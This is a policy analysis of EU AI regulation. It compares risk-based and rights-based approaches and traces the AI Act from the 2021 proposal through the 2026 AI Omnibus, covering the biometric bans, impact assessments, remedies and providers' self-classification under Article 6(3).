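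The Article 29 Working Party's *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection* (2014) supports Access Now on rights but is more mixed on risk. The Working Party objected to people presenting risk as an alternative to rights, but supported a risk-based approach as a way to scale compliance. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, it generally supported the approach and listed existing examples, including the rules on data security and sensitive data. *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (Palumbo, 2025) also traces the appeal of scalable duties in EU digital law to the discussions that preceded the GDPR.

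The EDPS described the GDPR most accurately, as "risk-based too" but in layers. Some duties apply to all processing of personal data, and organisations take on more duties as the risk rises.

| | Duties at every level of risk | Further measures where risks are greater |
|---|---|---|
| White Paper | Existing law only | Requirements on data, records, information, accuracy and oversight |
| GDPR | Data protection principles and individual rights | Impact assessment before processing |
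| EDPS proposal | Basic safeguards such as documentation and redress | Mitigation to match the harm; bans on some uses |
| Access Now proposal | Human rights impact assessment | Safeguards to match the findings; bans on some uses |

The GDPR therefore supports a minimum set of duties for every system, but it does not show that a law must choose between rights and risks. It also does not require an impact assessment for every use of data, so Access Now was asking for more than the GDPR, its model, requires.

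Two of the people behind Access Now's position returned to the comparison between rights-based and risk-based regulation after the EU adopted the AI Act. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer, Hidvégi and Zornetta (2024) argue that the Act weakens its protection of human rights by departing from the GDPR's rights-based approach. They add that industry celebrated the risk-based approach and that other countries are likely to copy it.

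Other legal scholars doubt that the two approaches are opposites. Vargas and De Gregorio find that EU risk regulation has come to rely more on constitutional values such as fundamental rights and less on scientific evidence. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, describes the Act as a risk-based framework with fundamental rights at its heart. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) also challenges Access Now's contrast, arguing that rights serve as tools for managing risk and balancing interests in the GDPR as well as the AI Act.

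### Ebers's case for better risk regulation

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, thinks the EU was right to start from risk but did so badly. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that regulators should weigh the benefits of AI as well as its harms, including what society loses by not using it. He also wants them to base risk categories on evidence, judge systems case by case and correct their judgements as they learn more. This would let them concentrate resources on the most dangerous systems. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research.

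Ebers points out that in medicine, some AI systems whose reasoning nobody can fully explain are much more accurate than transparent ones. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off. The example is persuasive partly because the patient who bears the risk could also benefit from a better diagnosis. Ana, by contrast, would be harmed by a wrong score while the city kept the savings.

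Ebers recognises this difficulty. Risk analysis usually covers society as a whole, so regulators may dismiss "even immense individual harms" if the overall balance is good. Ebers also agrees that human rights have a non-negotiable minimum and that an interference is either legal or illegal. Ebers concludes that a risk-based approach is "difficult to reconcile with the protection of fundamental rights". This is a substantial concession to Access Now from an advocate of risk-based regulation.

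Risk is still relevant to rights, because a court deciding whether an interference with a right is justified considers, among other things, how serious the interference is. An estimate of how many honest claimants the welfare office's software flags would help a judge decide Ana's case, but it could not settle on its own whether suspending her income was justified.

Access Now's argument is strongest as a claim about the order of questions and the burden of proof. Whoever wants to use a system that interferes with rights should first justify the interference, and only then use risk to decide on safeguards. The argument does not depend on all rights being absolute. Access Now is also right to distrust self-assessment and to call for bans on uses that no safeguard could make acceptable. Its demand for a full assessment of every system is the weakest part of its case, because basic duties for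 all systems would provide much of the protection with far less work.

### Automated gender recognition under both approaches

Access Now illustrated its argument with software that guesses people's gender from their faces or other characteristics. This software is widespread and many people consider it trivial, but Access Now argued that it systematically discriminates against trans and gender non-conforming people by assigning them the wrong gender.

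Suppose a shopping centre uses the software to choose which adverts passers-by see on its screens. Under the White Paper, the screens would probably not be high-risk, because retail was not among the Commission's examples and showing someone the wrong advert would have minor consequences. The exception for remote biometric identification would be hard to apply, because the software sorts people into groups without identifying them. A lawyer might argue that the screens were "intrusive surveillance", but unless that argument succeeded, the centre would only have to follow existing law.

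If border guards used the same software to check travellers against the gender in their passports, it would probably meet both criteria. The developer would have to improve the training data and accuracy, and an officer would have to oversee the results. Fewer trans travellers might then be questioned because of a mistake.

Under Access Now's general rule, the shopping centre would have to justify its screens before switching them on. It might struggle to explain why it needed to guess anyone's gender when it could show everyone the same adverts. But Access Now went further and listed automated gender "detection" among uses fundamentally incompatible with human rights, so the law would ban both systems. Greater accuracy would not change this, because the software would still assign people a gender without asking them.

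A harder case is a shop that only counts its visitors by gender and deletes the images at once. Nobody sees the result for any individual, and a misclassified person suffers no further consequence. A risk-based regulator would probably allow this, but Access Now's ban would cover it. Banning it is justified only if the classification itself is a serious wrong, or if permitting harmless uses would make the harmful ones too hard to control.

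The groups' demands on this subject grew. In June 2020, both EDRi and Access Now wanted a ban on AI that identifies sensitive traits in the delivery of essential services, which would cover border control but not shops. In early 2021, Access Now dropped the essential-services limit for gender recognition. In August, four months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, EDRi (2021) asked for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features.

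## The AI Act, from proposal to amendment

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. It takes the risk-based approach that Access Now had opposed. It bans some practices, allows high-risk systems only under specific duties, requires transparency from certain other systems, such as chatbots, and leaves most remaining AI to existing law.

The Act also wrote the EU's language on AI into law. Under *Article 1*, as published on the European Commission's website, its purpose is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", and at the same time to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights to a high standard and encourage innovation.

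### Who added the phrase, and what it can do in court

The 2021 proposal had no purpose clause. Its first article only listed what the regulation would contain. The Commission did write that AI rules should be human-centric, but in the explanatory memorandum, which is not part of the law.

Parliament added the clause in its June 2023 amendments. Its version gave the Act two main purposes, to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI and to ensure a high level of protection. In the final negotiations, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, put the internal market first and moved protection into a subordinate clause that begins "while ensuring".

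Parliament had also wanted to give the phrase some legal content. Another amendment would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, which closely matched six of the expert group's seven requirements. The negotiators dropped that amendment. The seven requirements appear only in a recital (an introductory paragraph that explains the law), where they are described as non-binding.

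A purpose clause still has some use in court. The EU Court of Justice interprets a provision by its wording, its context and the aims of the law, so a judge could cite the "high level of protection" to read an ambiguous exemption narrowly. A company's lawyer could argue against that reading by citing uptake and innovation from the same sentence.

Judges cannot use the clause to override clear wording or to create a duty that legislators left out. Ana, the claimant in the welfare office example, could not sue on the grounds that the office's software was not human-centric. Article 3 of the Act defines 70 terms, but not "human-centric" or "trustworthy".

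### What the groups asked for

On 30 November 2021, 114 organisations published a joint statement, which is on Amnesty International's website as *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch were among the statement's ten drafters. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* reports 115 signatories, presumably because another group joined later.

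The signatories called the proposal's risk-based approach "dysfunctional" because a system's risk depends partly on where and how people use it, which legislators cannot fully know in advance. They still accepted this structure rather than asking the EU to start again with a rights-based approach, and they asked for longer lists of banned and high-risk systems, with a procedure for updating them. They also pointed out that the proposal placed most duties on providers and gave affected people no rights.

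As Parliament, the Council and the Commission began their final negotiations in July 2023, 150 organisations signed a second statement, *EU Trilogues*, also published by Amnesty International. It repeated the main demands and opposed two changes that had appeared since 2021: a blanket exemption for national security, and an extra step that would let companies decide whether their own systems were high-risk.

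Smuha et al. had assessed the 2021 proposal against a standard they called "legally trustworthy" AI, based on fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. They found that the proposal had weak tests for interference with rights, lacked an effective system for enforcing rights and duties, and gave the public no meaningful right to participate. Like the digital rights groups, they kept the official term, in this case "trustworthy", and argued that the law should meet it.

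The coalition reviewed the result in April 2024, in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, published by Amnesty International (2024). The coalition's members wrote that they had wanted an approach in which "human-centric" is "not just a buzzword". Their review is a useful checklist, but several of its details are wrong or incomplete.

### Bans on biometric and emotion recognition systems

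*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the current wording of the bans. The table compares the bans with the demands of July 2023.

| Practice | Ban the groups demanded | Ban in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition and other remote biometric identification in public spaces | All users, no exceptions | Law enforcement only, with exceptions for finding victims and missing people, preventing serious threats and tracing suspects in serious crimes |
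| The same identification on recorded footage | All users, no exceptions | None |
| Emotion recognition | All uses | Workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Sorting people by any sensitive or protected attribute, and all categorisation in public spaces | Sorting individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for law enforcement |

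The coalition called the partial bans "an important signal" that the EU was willing to draw red lines. It also feared that the exceptions would make the remaining uses look legitimate, and wrote that the Act opened the way to legal live face recognition for the first time in the EU. This is partly right, but the Act does not itself authorise police use. A member state must first pass a law allowing it, and the police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority before each use. In an emergency, they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

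The coalition also wrote that the Act prohibits both emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in workplaces and education. Only the ban on emotion recognition is limited to those settings. The ban on categorisation also applies in places such as shops and public squares, so in this respect the Act is stronger than the review suggests. But its list of attributes omits gender, so the ban would not cover a shopping centre that guesses passers-by's gender to choose adverts. The 2021 statement had asked for a ban that covered gender identity.

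The groups' clearest losses concerned the state's use of AI against people with little power to object. Police and border guards may still use emotion recognition, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. The coalition argued that EU law requires governments to justify such exceptions case by case.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The 2021 proposal did not require deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. The groups asked for such an assessment before every use of a high-risk system, and the coalition counts its inclusion in Article 27 as a success. Deployers must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must normally send the results to a regulator.

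The coalition made three criticisms:

- Deployers must list the risks, but have no explicit duty to judge whether these are acceptable under fundamental rights law or to prevent them where possible.
- Negotiators removed a requirement to involve affected people and civil society.
- Police and migration authorities do not have to publish even a summary.

The first is the most serious because deployers can skip the necessity and proportionality test that a court would apply. A welfare office could complete every part of an Article 27 assessment, record that honest claimants may lose their income for three months, and still switch the software on. The assessment would help Ana's lawyer, though, because it would prove the office knew of the danger.

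The review also understates how narrowly Article 27 applies. It refers to deployers of high-risk systems in general, but the article covers mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with some uses in credit scoring and insurance. An ordinary company that screens job applicants with high-risk software does not have to make the assessment. In 2021 and 2023, the groups had asked for the duty to apply to all deployers.

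Much also depends on how deployers carry out the assessment. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) found gaps in the method and proposed the main elements of a model template.

### Remedies for affected people

AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the Commission's proposal had no individual rights or remedies. The final Act has two. *Article 85* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) lets "any natural or legal person" complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. *Article 86* (on the Commission's website) gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. BEUC claims some credit for this right in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision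 making* (2026).

The coalition objected that public interest organisations could not lodge complaints, but Article 85 allows legal persons to do so, and an association such as EDRi is a legal person. The groups had also asked in 2021 that a complaint should trigger an investigation, but the authority only has to take complaints into account in its work.

The review also omits a gain for consumers. The Act was added to the list of EU laws that consumer organisations, once approved, can enforce through collective court actions. This helps borrowers whom a bank's software has treated unlawfully, but probably not welfare claimants or asylum seekers, because they are not consumers in their dealings with the state.

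The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Because Ana's payments stop automatically, she might have to rely on the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions instead. Article 86 adds more protection for someone whose case an official decides with the help of a score.

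Neither article lets a person demand compensation or a new decision. *Recital 170* gives the legislators' reason, which is that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". If so, the complaint procedure is a useful addition. But the groups had asked for a right to an effective remedy within the Act because they doubted that existing remedies worked against opaque systems, and the recital contains no evidence that they do.

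### When providers decide that a system is not high-risk

Under the 2021 proposal, every system listed in Annex III was high-risk. The list includes many systems used in hiring, education, policing and access to benefits. The extra step that the groups opposed in 2023 remained in the Act as Article 6(3). It allows providers to treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

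According to *Article 6*, on the Commission's website, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. It must:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews the result;
- or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

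A system that profiles people is always high-risk. This exception protects Ana because scoring claimants for likely fraud is profiling, so the supplier of the welfare office's software could not use Article 6(3).

Some exemption is justified. For example, software that converts job applications into a standard file format is part of the hiring process but makes no decisions about applicants. The groups objected to self-assessment, as Access Now had in early 2021, and warned that larger companies would have an incentive to "under-classify" their systems.

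To make this conclusion public, *Article 49* of the Act, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires a provider that reaches it to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. The provider must also document its assessment and show it to the authorities on request. The coalition objected that information on policing and migration systems goes into a section of the database that the public cannot see.

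On 19 November 2025, the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the AI Omnibus because it was part of a package amending several digital laws. The proposal would have ended this duty to register. Providers would still have had to document their judgement, but an authority can hardly ask for a document if it does not know that the company has exempted itself, as *The AI Omnibus* (2026) points out. EDRi wrote this paper with Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and others. The groups and their partners campaigned against the deletion in early 2026, and Parliament and the Council rejected it in their agreement of 7 May.

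The groups succeeded only in part, because the negotiators reduced what providers must register. The old list, which Statewatch reproduces in *Annex II*, included a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the member states where the system was available. The current *Annex VIII*, on the Commission's website, omits both. EDRi says the first deletion removes the provider's reasons, which is a slight overstatement because providers must still name the condition in Article 6(3) on which they rely.

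Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts job applications and registers it as performing a "narrow procedural task". A journalist in Warsaw can still look up the tool, its stated purpose and the condition the company claims. The entry no longer includes the company's reasons for considering the sorting procedural, or whether the tool is sold in Poland. A regulator can obtain the full assessment on request, but someone must first give it a reason to make one.

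*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final text of the AI Omnibus, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It justifies the cuts as a way to reduce costs. The saving must be small, since providers still have to write the full assessment and the summary was short. Providers have also had to judge whether their systems are high-risk without final guidance. The Commission was supposed to issue its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft in July, when a public consultation on them closed.

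### What else the AI Omnibus changed

Parliament adopted the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems listed by use in Annex III, such as hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

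EDRi gives the first delay as 15 months, but the dates are 16 months apart.

For some systems the delay will last much longer. The Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly. Under the final text, a provider that sells one unit before that date can keep selling the same model under this exemption. EDRi warned that this rewards companies for rushing products out before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline is unchanged, but the postponement gives authorities 16 more months to acquire systems that don't have to comply until then. If Ana's welfare office bought its software in 2027, the software might not have to meet the high-risk duties until 2030.

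The impact assessment remains, despite what EDRi described as industry pressure to remove or replace it. Deployers may now refer to relevant parts of a data protection assessment instead of repeating them. This is sensible where the two overlap, but EDRi fears that some deployers will treat the data protection assessment as sufficient. That assessment may miss harms that do not involve personal data.

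Another change makes it harder for equality bodies and similar authorities to investigate. Under the Act, they must now obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, although they keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

Rights are at stake on both sides of the debate over sensitive data. The AI Omnibus allows more companies and public bodies to process data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. EDRi objected that this could make the use of such data routine. But without such data, a welfare office may not be able to tell that its software flags one ethnic group more often than others.

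The AI Omnibus also added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The second ban targets "nudifier" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

Apps built to produce such images are banned outright. A general-purpose image generator falls under the ban only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the images with it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, so its provider can comply by adding safeguards. EDRi agreed that the harm was severe, but objected that legislators had rushed the bans through instead of using the Act's procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. It also feared that vague wording on intimate images would lead companies to remove lawful sexual content. Legislators had meanwhile left emotion recognition by police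 and border guards untouched.

Legislators postponed the Act's main duties in the AI Omnibus but did not change its purpose clause. The Omnibus amended Article 1 only to add slightly larger companies to a line about supporting innovation, and its first recital repeats the aim of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI".

### Verdicts on the Act and its amendment

EDRi and its partners wrote that the AI Omnibus "should never have been put forward" and urged members of Parliament to reject it. They acknowledged that the negotiators had saved registration and the impact assessments, but called this damage control. They also worried about the precedent, because companies had learned they could reopen a law before it applied.

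Parliament had backed its initial position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports Parliament's argument that the delay would give time to prepare guidance and technical standards, and that fixed dates would make the law predictable. The final text also states that the amendments do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks to achieve.

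Parliament had a real problem to solve, because the standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their authorities. Companies would have had to meet duties without knowing exactly what these required. EDRi replied that guidance and money for regulators would have been a better solution, though neither could have produced the missing standards by August 2026. The claim about protection is harder to accept, because although most of the high-risk duties remain in the law, someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027 has less protection than they would have had under the original timetable.

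Scholars also disagree about the Act as a whole. Pavlidis finds that fundamental rights serve in it as legal thresholds, which help decide whether a system is allowed and which duties apply. The face recognition provisions and Article 6(3) support this reading, but they differ in who decides. A judge or independent authority decides whether a police search using live face recognition is necessary and proportionate. Under Article 6(3), the company selling the system first decides whether the system poses a significant risk to anyone's rights, and a regulator may never check that decision.

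Raposo (2026) finds the Act too demanding. The legislators partly agreed, writing in the AI Omnibus that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", although they blamed late standards and slow national preparations. Raposo's criticism is compatible with that of the digital rights groups, because most of the burden consists of testing, documentation and risk management that companies owe to regulators. These duties can be expensive for a company without giving a person harmed by its system any right under the Act to compensation or a new decision. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.
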